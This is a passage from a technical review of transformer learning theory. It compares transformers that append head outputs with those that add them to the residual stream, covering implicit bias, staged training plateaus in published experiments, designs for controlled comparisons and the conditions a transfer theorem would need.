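Whether this helps depends on the embeddings. Random overlaps have random signs, so they add noise to the scores of unseen pairs. But if similar tokens have similar embeddings, the additive transformer can apply what it learned about one to the other. One-hot inputs are all equally different, so a concatenated transformer with merged attention has no such basis for generalizing. If two features have the same vector, Z has no inverse and their scores must be equal, so the data fix the unknown score at 1.

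### When data leave no choice

One objection is that a bias matters only when more than one solution fits the data. If training also included the fourth entry of the small matrix, every version that fits the data would have the same scores. With enough examples, the data may determine the function completely, and every parameterization that can represent that function would then have it as the optimum.

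How much data this takes depends on the model. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba et al., 2025) analyses a single attention head that learns to imitate another one. For simplicity, the head uses one matrix W for both queries and keys, so its attention matrix is WWᵀ. The paper compares training W with training a symmetric attention matrix directly. Weight decay penalizes the nuclear norm of the attention matrix in the first case and its Frobenius norm in the second. The bias therefore comes partly from explicit regularization, but the norms are the same as before.

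As an example, suppose the tokens are Gaussian with 100 dimensions, each sequence has two tokens, and the target matrix has rank 5. A symmetric 100 × 100 matrix has 5,050 free entries. Each noiseless sequence fixes two combinations of them, so 2,525 sequences are enough to determine the matrix, whatever the bias. The formula of Boncoraglio and colleagues implies that the factored model, with weight decay close to zero, recovers the target from only about 460 sequences.

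In this example, the difference disappears above about 2,500 sequences. Between 460 and 2,500, many symmetric matrices fit the data perfectly, but only the nuclear-norm bias selects the right one. More generally, the number of sequences needed is proportional to the dimension times the rank for the factored model and to the square of the dimension for the merged one. With a little noise and the best amount of weight decay for each model, the factored model had lower test error at every sample size compared, even though the merged one can represent more functions. The derivation uses methods from statistical physics and comes with a proof sketch, and simulations with Adam agree with it.

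The reply works well for the hidden-graph task of Nichani and colleagues, where training uses unlimited data. Apart from the small constant ε in the loss, a model's excess loss over the minimum is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token probabilities and its predictions. By a standard inequality, if the excess is δ, the average error in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most √(δ/2). If a concatenated and an additive transformer both get within 0.02 of the minimum, then on average each is off by at most 0.1 and their predictions differ by at most 0.2. As both losses approach the minimum, the two models' predictions must approach each other on typical training sequences, whatever the models' biases.

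This agreement holds only for inputs that training covers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion ordered pairs, and many of them may never occur in a position where their score matters. Even an enormous dataset leaves the scores for those pairs undetermined, like the fourth entry of the small matrix.

Even when there is a unique best solution, the two models may not both find it. Tarzanagh and colleagues show that gradient descent on merged attention can also converge to a locally optimal choice of tokens, which beats its closest competitors but isn't the best available. They trained both parameterizations on 500 random problems at each of several dimensions, with five sequences of five tokens per problem. The share of runs that reached the global solution rose toward 100 percent as the dimension grew, but at lower dimensions some runs settled on locally optimal tokens. Overlap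 can give the wrong token a temporary lead early in training, and that lead might take one model to a local solution that the other avoids.

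## Do standard transformers in experiments behave as the concatenated theory predicts?

The equations show that the two models can differ in speed, interference and bias, but they don't show whether these differences matter in a standard transformer. Several papers that prove theorems about concatenated transformers also train standard ones to test their main predictions. The table describes three such experiments, all with two-layer models. Calculations below without a named source are our own.

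| | Nichani and colleagues | Varre and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hidden graph with 10 tokens and 20 positions | Trigrams with 3 tokens and 32 positions | Connectivity of 20-node graphs |
| Stream width | 30 | 35 | 512 |
| Inputs | Random vectors, frozen | One-hot or learned vectors | Linear map of the adjacency matrix |
| Attention function | Softmax | Softmax | Normalized ReLU |
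| MLPs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evidence | Average first-layer attention after training | Loss and first-layer attention during training | Accuracy by distance and on unfamiliar graphs |

None of these experiments starts the two architectures from the same function, so none can show whether they compute the same function after every update. The experiments test whether the models pass through the same stages or reach similar solutions.

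### Recovering a hidden graph

Nichani and colleagues trained an additive transformer on the task from their main theorem. They drew the token and position vectors from a Gaussian distribution, gave them a typical length of 1 and kept them fixed. Each attention layer had one head, and an MLP with 30 hidden units sat between the layers. After training, they averaged the first layer's attention over 1,024 sequences. The average approximately matched the graph, so positions with a parent attended mainly to that parent.

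Gradient descent found the parents even though the narrow stream makes this a demanding test. By the earlier estimate for 30 random vectors in 30 dimensions, a gradient step on one score changes the other scores by more in total than it changes the intended one. The second layer has even less room. It has to distinguish 10 current tokens from 10 copied ones, and the 20 position vectors may still be in the stream, so up to 40 features share 30 dimensions.

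However, an average over sequences can hide differences between them. First-layer attention is the same for every sequence in the reduced concatenated model, but in the additive model it can also depend on the tokens. If a position's attention to its parent is 95 percent in half of the sequences and 55 percent in the rest, its average is the same as if it were 75 percent in every sequence.

A high average limits this variation. If the average is 90 percent, the parent can get less than half of the attention in at most 20 percent of sequences. But Nichani and colleagues show the additive result only as a plot. The average attention to the parent that they report, 0.837, is for concatenated transformers. Computing the position-position table PᵀAP from the additive weights would be a more direct check, because this table doesn't depend on the tokens in a sequence.

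One result differs from the theory. On a random graph, positions without a parent attended to the first token in the sequence, whereas the theorem predicts that they attend almost uniformly. Position 11, for example, should give each available position about 9 percent of its attention.

Interference could explain this. Suppose training raises the score between a position and its parent, position 1. Part of the update also raises the score between the token at that position and position 1, which affects any other position containing the same token. In random graphs like those Nichani and colleagues use elsewhere, half of the positions have no parent, and the rest each have one drawn uniformly from the earlier positions. Position 1 then has about 1.7 children on average, compared with 0.3 for position 10. Updates that reach parentless positions through shared tokens would therefore favour position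 1.

Attending to the first token could also be useful. If parentless positions copy the vector for position 1, the second layer can learn to recognize this vector and ignore those positions. The reduced model can't do this, because it fixes the necessary block of the second attention matrix at zero. Restoring uniform attention at parentless positions should raise the loss if the model uses the first token as a marker, but not if this attention is only a side effect.

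### Plateaus in the same order

Varre and colleagues provide better evidence about training because they tracked the loss and attention patterns over time. On trigrams, where each token depends on the two before it, the heads of their simplified concatenated model went through the three stages described earlier, from uniform attention to one head attending to each of the two relevant tokens. The loss changed little during each stage and fell quickly between stages.

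They then trained a standard attention-only transformer, once with one-hot embeddings and once with learned ones. The loss again fell in stages, and the heads ended up attending to the same two tokens. At the middle plateau, either both heads attended to the previous token, as in the concatenated model, or one did while the other had not yet formed a clear pattern.

Both arrangements can produce a bigram prediction, which uses only the current token to predict the next one. The theorem about near-stationary points also allows both, since an inactive head can have any attention pattern as long as nothing uses its output. So the two transformers can pass through the same stage without matching heads.

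The choice of embeddings narrows down what the stages depend on. With 3 tokens and 32 positions, the one-hot input vectors don't overlap with each other, but they fill all 35 coordinates of the additive stream, so the heads' outputs have to share those coordinates. A concatenated stream with two heads would instead grow to 105 coordinates after the first layer. The stages still appeared despite this overlap between inputs and outputs. They also appeared with learned embeddings, where the input vectors changed during training.

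The order of the stages must come mainly from the model, because the data don't make the previous token more informative than the token two back. In five runs of the simplified model with different random starts, the heads never learned to attend two tokens back before learning to attend one token back. If both orders were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 32.

Varre and colleagues suggest that the residual connection causes this order. It already gives the second layer the current token, so a first-layer head only has to copy the previous token at earlier positions for the model to find matches. To match the preceding token instead, the model would have to copy that token at the final position and the token from two places back at earlier positions. An additive transformer has the same residual connection, so this explanation should apply to it too.

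The experiments can't show whether the additive model stays on its plateaus for longer, as separate query and key matrices with small starting weights would predict. Several other settings changed along with the architecture:

| Setting | Simplified concatenated model | Standard additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 5 tokens | 3 tokens |
| Dirichlet parameter for the transition probabilities | 0.5 | 1 |
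| Learning rate for Adam | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Weight decay | None | 0.0001 |
| Training steps | 16,384 | 4,096 |

The models may also differ in how they produce probabilities. The simplified model averages one-hot vectors, so its output is already a probability distribution. A standard transformer normally applies a softmax to its output scores. For the softmax to give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, successive scores must differ by ln 3.5 (about 1.25) and ln 2 (about 0.69). The simplified model's averages equal the probabilities, so they differ by 0.5 and 0.1. No single scaling factor turns these averages into the right scores, since the first difference needs a factor of about 2.5 and the second a factor of about 6.9.

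As one solution, Varre and colleagues propose an MLP that approximates the logarithm. Without one, a standard transformer may plateau at slightly different losses from those of exact bigram and trigram estimators, even if it goes through the same stages.

MLPs can also change the stages themselves. In another experiment by Varre and colleagues, a two-layer model with MLPs had only one intermediate plateau, during which it predicted from overall token frequencies. One head then learned to attend to both preceding tokens at once, and there was no bigram plateau.

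A likely reason is that an MLP can decode a mixture of tokens. If a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to the last two tokens, it produces different averages for "a b" and "b a", and an MLP can convert each average into a separate code. The description of this model doesn't specify whether it adds or appends its outputs. In either case, the experiment shows that a sequence of stages seen in attention-only models may not occur in full transformers.

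### A limit of nine links

Of the models Ye and colleagues tested, the standard transformer differs most from the concatenated one. It has MLPs and layer normalization before each layer, and its input is the adjacency matrix without the identity matrix beside it. But it keeps the modified attention function, which uses a normalized ReLU instead of softmax. Agreement between these models therefore doesn't show that the theory holds for softmax attention.

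Width is unlikely to limit the standard model in this experiment, because its stream has 512 dimensions, more than the 160 needed to copy a two-layer concatenated transformer for 20 nodes. Ye and colleagues trained it on one billion random graphs, using each graph only once.

The theory predicts that two layers can handle paths of up to nine links and three layers paths of up to 27. Ye and colleagues tested this with two layers on 24-node graphs and three layers on 64-node graphs. Concatenated transformers were at least 99 percent accurate for pairs within the predicted distances and less accurate beyond them. The two-layer standard transformer also became unreliable beyond nine links.

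This agreement is notable because the proof of the limit doesn't cover the standard transformer, since it requires non-negative weights and slightly larger graphs. But the standard model's limit may have another explanation. The model predicted almost all of the random test graphs perfectly, which suggests either that pairs more than nine links apart were rare or that it often guessed them correctly. If they were rare, the model may have failed on them because it saw too few in training.

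Training a three-layer standard transformer on the same graphs could help distinguish between these explanations. If depth sets the limit, the third layer should make longer paths easier to predict, but the limit should stay near nine if it is due to rare training examples.

Ye and colleagues' other comparison is stronger because it tests an intervention. The standard transformer had earlier failed on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. Long paths didn't cause the failure, because connected nodes were at most nine links apart. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers fixed it. The concatenated theory predicts that training will favour the algorithm over the shortcut if the data contain only graphs within the model's capacity. When Ye and colleagues restricted the training data this way, the standard transformer learned to handle the two-chain graphs. It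 also did better on graphs made of two separate groups of fully linked nodes.

The change to the data based on the theory also worked in a substantially different model. This supports the theory's claim that long paths encourage the shortcut and false connections discourage it. But these opposing effects come from the task and the loss, and don't require separate coordinates or a particular weight trajectory, so the result is weaker evidence for the detailed equations of the concatenated model.

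A more specific prediction is that the best cutoff for path length equals the model's capacity. Ye and colleagues tested several cutoffs on one-layer concatenated transformers with eight nodes, whose capacity is three links. With a cutoff of two, the models solved chains of two nodes but not three. With a cutoff of four, they struggled with both. A cutoff of three gave the best overall results. For a two-layer standard transformer, one could test whether a cutoff of 9 works better than 6 or 12.

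Another test would be to include a small share of graphs with paths beyond their capacity when training standard transformers. Concatenated transformers trained this way still solved the two-chain graphs perfectly as long as the algorithmic channel accounted for more than about 90 percent of the squared size of the weights. The test would show whether the performance of standard transformers deteriorates at a similar threshold.

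Ye and colleagues also found that each layer of the trained standard transformer treats relabelled graphs almost alike, which matches one assumption of the training analysis. But the standard weights don't split neatly into algorithmic and heuristic channels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heuristic grows and then shrinks.

The standard transformer's outputs could show whether it follows the predicted stages. In a graph made of two fully linked groups of ten nodes, 100 pairs have one node in each group, and the shortcut predicts a connection for all of them if it predicts connections within the groups. If the transformer followed the stages, the number of false connections on this graph would rise early in training and fall later. Counting them doesn't require the two models to have comparable weights.

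### Comparing predictions with a known algorithm

Attention maps and accuracy describe only part of what a transformer computes. D'Angelo and Flammarion make a more complete comparison, using a task in which a model must infer how far back to look. They report that transformers trained from scratch with Adam closely match the paper's three-layer construction in predictions, attention patterns and learned transition probabilities. Deeper models performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

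Comparing predictions is useful because transformers with different weights can compute the same function. In the construction, for example, the first attention matrix contains the logarithms of the transition probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score for one query token changes the scores but not the attention, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

This evidence concerns only the trained solution. Adam might reach the construction through different intermediate algorithms in an additive and a concatenated model. Testing this would require comparing both models' predictions throughout training, ideally on sequences for which the candidate algorithms give different predictions.

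### Why larger models offer only weak evidence

When larger architectures are compared, they usually differ in more than how their layers combine outputs. The Transformer Programs of Friedman and colleagues append outputs, but they also restrict what each head can read and attend to. If such a model learns more slowly than a standard transformer or reaches a lower accuracy, these restrictions could be the reason.

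In image recognition, a ResNet adds a block's output to its input, while a DenseNet appends each layer's output as new channels. DenseNet layers typically add only a few channels each, and both networks apply nonlinear functions between layers. The equivalence theorem for attention-only transformers doesn't apply to these networks, so a difference in their performance could come from what they can compute as well as how they train.

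Some newer transformers change the residual stream without fully concatenating it. DenseFormer averages earlier representations with trained weights and gives the result to later layers. Hyper-connections keep several parallel versions of the stream and mix them with learned weights. Both add weights that an ordinary transformer lacks. Faster training would show that changing the residual connections can help, but not whether two models with the same function class follow the same path during training.

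### A controlled comparison

A controlled experiment would start both models from the same function and change one simplification at a time. We can draw random weights for an additive transformer, compute the matrix Z and use the equivalence theorem's formulas to set the concatenated weights. Both models should then give the same predictions before training, apart from rounding errors. Training would use the same sequences in the same order for both.

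The hidden-graph task is small enough to run many times. With 10 tokens, 20 positions, two layers and one head per layer, the concatenated transformer has only 5,700 weights. Plain gradient descent is the best optimizer for the first comparison, because merely rotating the stream can change how a model trains with Adam.

Adding and factoring can be separated by an intermediate model, a concatenated transformer with separate queries and keys. If the additive model starts with Q and K, the intermediate one starts with

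Q̃ = ZᵀQ and K̃ = ZᵀK.

Both then have the same attention matrix, Ã = Q̃K̃ᵀ. If the embeddings stay fixed, the first-layer scores follow

concatenated: dÃ/dt = −(∇K̃K̃ᵀ + Q̃Q̃ᵀ∇)

additive: dÃ/dt = −(M∇K̃K̃ᵀ + Q̃Q̃ᵀ∇M)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to Ã and M is the Gram matrix of the input features. The equations differ only in M, so comparing these two models measures the effect of overlap in the first layer. Comparing the intermediate model with one that trains Ã directly measures the effect of factoring.

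The following comparisons would test the main simplifications:

| Change | How to match the starting functions | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the concatenated model with its wide additive copy, with embeddings, keys and values frozen | Use the theorem's formulas | Errors in the code, since the two must agree at every step |
| Train queries and keys separately in the concatenated model | Choose factors whose product is the original attention matrix | The effect of factoring |
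| Add outputs instead of appending them, with embeddings and values frozen | Convert the additive weights with Z | The effect of overlapping features |
| Train the value matrices in the additive model | Keep the same weights and unfreeze the values | The effect of changing what heads write |
| Train the embeddings in the additive model | Keep the same weights and unfreeze the embeddings | The effect of changing the feature vectors |
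| Add an MLP | Set its output matrix to zero at the start | The effect of further nonlinear processing |

The theorem's conversion doesn't cover layer normalization, so it needs a separate test. One could train additive transformers with and without it and see whether the stages found in the earlier comparisons persist.

These changes may interact. For example, factoring could delay attention long enough for the value matrices to reduce the overlap between features. Testing each change alone would miss this, so the experiment should at least include all four combinations of adding or appending with merged or factored attention.

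An experiment could test the effect of overlap by keeping the stream's width at 120 and comparing 30 orthonormal input vectors with 30 vectors whose inner products are 0.2. Since both sets are linearly independent, suitable weights can give the two models the same starting function. Changing the width instead would not isolate overlap, because it would also change the number of weights.

The experiment should compare the two models' predictions on a fixed set of test sequences throughout training. The average total variation distance between their predictions at each step would test whether the models compute the same function. Repeating the comparison after rescaling time would show whether one model follows the same path faster. If the speed ratio changes during training, one could compare the models when each first reaches a given loss.

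We can judge the size of these differences by comparing them with ordinary variation between runs. Suppose two concatenated models with different random starts differ by an average of 0.05 in total variation at a given loss on some task. If a matched concatenated-additive pair differs by 0.01, the random start matters more than the architecture for that task. If the pair differs by 0.2, the architecture matters much more.

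The training data should also leave some behaviour undetermined, because unlimited data can hide differences in implicit bias. For example, the experiment could hold out some token combinations for testing. Both models might fit the training combinations perfectly and still make different predictions on the held-out ones.

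## Which training results can be proved for additive transformers themselves?

An experiment with matched concatenated and additive models can measure how much they differ on one task, but a proof about the additive transformer itself would make that comparison unnecessary. Several papers have analysed training without replacing addition by concatenation, though most use other simplifications that keep features separate. Calculations below without a named source are our own.

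*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues) explains how a two-layer transformer forms an induction head. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of weight settings that gradient descent never leaves. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the weights early in training on ordinary text. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can fit its training data. All four papers study models that add each head's output to the residual stream, but they differ in what they hold fixed.

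| Work | Layers | Fixed or merged weights | Training | Room in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Birth of a Transformer* | 2 | Random embeddings and most value and output matrices fixed; Q fixed at the identity | One gradient step for each matrix in turn | Wide enough for random vectors to be nearly orthogonal |
| Musat and colleagues | Any number | Embeddings and values fixed; Q and K merged | Attention and output matrices together | A separate subspace for each head's output |
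| Im and colleagues | Up to √T/4 for sequences of T tokens | One-hot inputs; Q and K merged | All matrices together, for a few steps | One coordinate per token, with none to spare |
| Qin and colleagues | 1, with an MLP | Input vectors fixed; nothing merged | All matrices together, from suitable initial weights | No separate subspaces |

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Structure*, prove that a one-layer attention model learns simple features before complex ones. Their proof doesn't cover additive transformers, because the model has no residual stream and its two kinds of features occupy separate coordinates from the start.

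### An induction head in three gradient steps

In the task of Bietti and colleagues, each sequence contains trigger tokens. A trigger is always followed by the same output token within a sequence, but that token changes from one sequence to the next. When the trigger appears again, the model has to find what followed it before.

The random value matrices have much the same effect as appending. A random matrix maps a token's vector to a new one nearly perpendicular to it, so a copied token gets an almost separate direction. At a width of 128, which most of the experiments use, the typical overlap between the two vectors is about 0.09.

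Adding a position vector to each token vector also interferes little with the first gradient step when the position is unrelated to the label. Suppose a matrix is trained to predict the label from the sum of the two vectors. The expected gradient for each label depends on the difference between the average input for that label and the overall average. The position part is the same in both averages, so it cancels. With N equally common labels and a learning rate of η, one step from a zero matrix raises the correct score by about η/N and changes the others by only about η/N². This calculation assumes unlimited data and nearly orthogonal embeddings.

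The proof applies this idea to three matrices in turn:

1. The second layer's output matrix learns to predict whatever token the head attends to. Attention is still uniform, but the correct output token always occurs somewhere earlier in the sequence, which gives it an advantage over other tokens.
2. The second layer's attention matrix learns to match the trigger with copies of itself.
3. The first layer's attention matrix learns to attend to the previous position.

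Nichani and colleagues prove that training a concatenated transformer produces the same circuit, but they train the two attention matrices in the opposite order. The two orders are compatible because Nichani and colleagues fix the output matrix and give the second attention matrix a small positive initialization, which together weakly achieve what the first two steps do here.

Both proofs also imply that the first layer learns faster at early positions, because its gradient for position i contains a factor of 1/i when attention is uniform. In experiments by Bietti and colleagues, the first layer did learn to attend to the previous token much sooner in the first 64 positions than in later ones. They suggest this is likely also because triggers usually first appear early in the sequence.

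However, the proof doesn't keep the shared stream throughout. In the second step, queries and values read only the original embeddings, while keys read only the first layer's output. In the third step, first-layer attention reads only positions, and its values read only tokens. These restrictions remove unwanted terms, as the blocks of zeros do in the reduced concatenated model. The third step also replaces the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation.

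The bounds are also loose. In the second step, the useful signal is of order 1/T and the bound on the error is of order T/N, where N is now the vocabulary size. The signal is guaranteed to dominate only if N is much larger than T². The experiments use sequences of T = 256 tokens, so N would have to be far above 65,000, but their vocabulary has 65 characters. Training succeeds anyway, and Bietti and colleagues describe part of the error bound as crude.

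Experiments in which all three matrices train support the order in the proof. When Bietti and colleagues froze the second layer's output matrix for the first 300 iterations, the attention matrices learned nothing during that time. The second layer's attention was also easier to learn before the first layer's than after it, but training both together worked better than either order.

### An additive model that trains like a concatenated one

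Musat and colleagues train the attention and output matrices together rather than in artificial stages. Their theorem covers tasks, such as induction and its multi-step versions, in which the model predicts a token from a list of short blocks. Some tokens come in associated pairs, and each block starts at a random position.

The argument uses symmetry, much as Ye and colleagues do for graphs. Swapping one associated pair of tokens with another, or shifting the position of a block, doesn't change how likely the data are. If the weights have these symmetries, the expected gradient has them too. Each token block of the gradient can then contain only two kinds of entries, those linking a token to itself and those linking it to its partner. Gradient descent on unlimited data therefore preserves this structure.

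For two layers with one head each, the structure leaves 28 free numbers, of which four grow noticeably in training. Three of these form an induction head, and the fourth encodes memorized pairs, which let the model predict the current token's usual partner without using the context. Muşat and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, had earlier proved that a concatenated model's training stays within 19 dimensions and found that three of those dimensions account for the induction head. Both analyses identify the same circuit, although their tasks and total numbers of dimensions differ.

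The 2026 theorem assumes that the embeddings of common tokens are perpendicular, have equal length and add up to zero. Nonzero perpendicular vectors can't add up to zero, because the inner product of their sum with any one of them is that vector's squared length. A small repair is to use unit vectors with pairwise inner products of −1/(n − 1) for n tokens. These add up to zero and keep the symmetry that the proof needs. For 1,000 tokens the inner product is about −0.001, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

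The more important assumption is that each head's value matrix preserves lengths and angles and writes to a subspace that the stream hasn't used. In suitable orthonormal coordinates, adding such an output is the same as appending it. Rotating the coordinates doesn't affect gradient descent on a merged attention matrix, so this additive model trains exactly like a concatenated one with the same inputs. Musat and colleagues acknowledge that it also needs the same exponentially growing width. They only sketch an extension to trained value matrices.

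The theorem also doesn't cover weights that start outside the symmetric set. All-zero attention and output matrices are in the set, but random ones almost never are. In experiments, the weights moved closer to the set during training, but nobody has proved that they must.

Within the set, the analysis describes a competition in which memorization develops first and removes most of the error that would train the induction head. The hidden-graph task rules out this competition. If a fraction f_r of the tokens are too rare to memorize and a fraction f_v of the common tokens have an unusual partner, the gradient for the induction head is multiplied by about f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v. With f_r = 0.1 and f_v = 0.2, it falls to about 28 percent of its size without memorization. Bietti and colleagues likewise found that their model usually learned general statistics on which token follows which before it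 formed an induction head.

### What happens when the value matrices train too?

Im and colleagues prove a theorem for several layers with trained values, a setting closer to an ordinary additive transformer. The stream has one coordinate per vocabulary token, and the one-hot inputs already use all of them, so every head has to add its output to the same coordinates.

The analysis works because the weights start at or near zero, so the heads add almost nothing at first and the stream stays close to the original input. Im and colleagues show that the leading part of each matrix is then a fixed statistic of the text multiplied by a number that grows with training. For the output matrix, the statistic measures how often one token follows another. For the value and attention matrices, it combines this with how often tokens appear in each other's contexts.

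Let t = sη, where s is the number of steps and η is the learning rate. The table gives the approximate growth for many small steps. We calculated the second row ourselves for a concatenated transformer that has no value matrices and also starts at zero, on text where uniform attention already helps the prediction.

| Model | Output matrix | Value matrices | Attention matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with trained values | t | t²/2 | t⁴/8 |
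| Concatenated, without values | t | None | t²/2 |

Both models learn output weights first and attention later. But at t = 0.02, the attention factor is 10,000 times smaller in the additive model. Its attention can't learn until the output and value matrices have both grown, while in the concatenated model only the output matrix has to grow first.

The theorem covers no more than the first 5√T/8 training steps, or 10 steps for 256-token sequences, because it requires η to be at least 1/T and t to be at most 5/(8√T). For attention, the stated error bound is also larger than the predicted weights unless the norm of the relevant text statistic is more than 104 times the number of steps, which seems unlikely for a statistic built from averages. The experiments are better evidence, since Im and colleagues found that trained weights closely matched the formulas even after the early period.

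All layers have the same leading terms at this stage. No layer has yet specialized in finding previous tokens or matching copies, so the theorem covers only training before an induction head would form. It supports the claim that the two designs begin learning in a similar order, but not that they develop the same circuit.

Qin and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to a perfect fit, but only for a one-layer transformer. From suitable initial weights, each step reduces the squared error by at least a fixed proportion, which depends on the smallest singular value of the attention layer's output after the residual addition. Uniform attention gives every token the same output, so without the residual connection this singular value would be zero and the guarantee would fail.

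Adding the input restores full rank for typical value matrices but not for all, although Qin and colleagues state that it does so whenever the input has full rank. For example, if two tokens have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), attention is uniform and unmasked, and the value matrix is −I, then each head output is (−0.5, −0.5). Adding the inputs gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are linearly dependent. Appending the outputs to the inputs would preserve the original vectors for any value matrix. The additive result therefore needs an assumption that rules out such cancellation, and its conditions on the initial weights do so.

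The guarantee concerns the loss on the training data, not the mechanism. Two models could both satisfy it and still attend to different tokens.

### What a transfer theorem would have to show

Another approach would be to keep the proofs for concatenated transformers and bound how far an additive transformer can differ from a concatenated one. None of the papers above proves such a bound. The formulas in earlier sections show which quantities a proof would have to control throughout training.

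| Requirement | Quantity to control | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Features barely overlap | Gram matrix of the token and position vectors | I |
| Heads write to separate subspaces | Gram matrix of the original and copied features | I |
| Queries and keys learn at similar speeds in all relevant directions | Q̃Q̃ᵀ and K̃K̃ᵀ, where Q̃ = ZᵀQ and K̃ = ZᵀK | cI, with c well above zero |
| The correct score keeps its lead | Gap between the largest and second-largest updates | Larger than the interference |

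For the two requirements about overlap, suppose the additive model has merged attention and fixed features. Its scores then change at the rate −M∇M instead of −∇. If every singular value of M − I is at most ε, the two rates differ by at most (2ε + ε²)‖∇‖, which is about 10 percent of the gradient's size when ε = 0.05.

Random features meet this requirement only at large widths. With n random vectors in d dimensions, ε is about 2√(n/d) + n/d, so 30 features need a width of about 49,000 to bring ε down to 0.05, even before any layer adds copies.

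Separate query and key matrices add the third requirement. If Q̃Q̃ᵀ and K̃K̃ᵀ both stay close to cI, the scores follow the merged model's path at 2c times its speed. If both are close to zero, attention gets stuck on a plateau. Random queries and keys of moderate size can avoid the plateau and still give small initial scores. An appendix to *Birth of a Transformer* uses this kind of initialization to argue that two factors can store the same associations as one matrix, with each factor contributing half.

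That argument requires a head with many more dimensions than there are features. With 30 random features and a 64-dimensional head, the largest eigenvalue of K̃K̃ᵀ is typically about 20 times the smallest. Training would then change the scores much faster in some directions than in others, even though neither factor is small. A theorem for heads of ordinary size might have to be limited to showing that training reaches the same final circuit, without showing that it follows the same path.

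The last requirement depends on the task. In the earlier example of two-token Markov chains, the loss gradient raises position 2's score for its parent 5.8 times as fast as position 20's score for its own parent, partly because of the 1/i factor. Suppose the query vectors for positions 2 and 20 overlap by 0.2 and no other features overlap. Position 20 then gets a fifth of position 2's update, which at the first step raises position 20's score for position 1 just above its score for position 19, its true parent. Random vectors in a 30-wide stream typically overlap by about this much.

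The formulas above leave out layer normalization, which would require a further condition. Existing proofs tend to avoid this problem. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-stage training brings the loss close to its minimum for Markov chains, but it omits the MLP's layer normalizations in the first stage and restores them in the second. Its first-layer attention keys also use a single number for each position, so overlapping position vectors of the kind considered here don't arise in the proof.

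### Why a bound at initialization isn't enough

Wide random embeddings and value matrices can meet the overlap requirements at the start of training, but gradient descent changes both. For example, if two perpendicular unit vectors each gain a component of 0.5 in the same new direction, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.2. In the model of Chen, Lin and colleagues, the embeddings line up before attention starts to learn.

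Training can also move value matrices toward overlap. The leading term that Im and colleagues derive maps tokens to the same coordinates that the inputs use. This shows that gradient descent can use the value matrices without first forming separate subspaces. Their stream has no spare coordinates, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a wider one.

Small differences can also grow. Suppose the additive gradient is always within 0.01 of the concatenated one, and differences between the weights can grow at a rate of up to 1. The standard bound on the distance between the two paths after time t is 0.01(eᵗ − 1), which is 0.017 at time 1 and 1.47 at time 5. Such a bound soon becomes useless near a plateau, where small differences determine which feature grows first.

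In the three-layer experiments of Musat and colleagues, an induction head can use any two of the three layers, and the initial weights determine which pair it uses. Some of the boundaries between these outcomes are sharp, so two models with similar initial weights develop different circuits if they start on opposite sides of such a boundary. A transfer theorem would have to exclude initial weights near these boundaries or count the different circuits as the same solution.

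One could prove a transfer theorem by considering the first time any of the requirements fails. Until then, the additive model stays close to the concatenated one, so the known proof bounds how long learning takes. If the embeddings and values can't move far enough in that time to violate a requirement, all the requirements hold throughout learning.

Lower learning rates for the embeddings would make this argument easier. Suppose that gradient flow trains them at r times the speed of the attention matrices. The total fall in the loss limits how far they can move. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, after time t the distance is at most

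√(r t × fall in loss).

If the loss falls by 2 over a time of 100, then r = 1 allows a distance of up to 14, which is too large to be useful. Keeping the distance below 0.1 requires r to be at most 1/20,000. For embeddings that start orthonormal, this keeps ε below about 0.21. The value matrices and any other weights that the concatenated proof holds fixed would need a similar limit. A theorem of this kind looks feasible, but it would apply to a transformer whose embeddings barely train.
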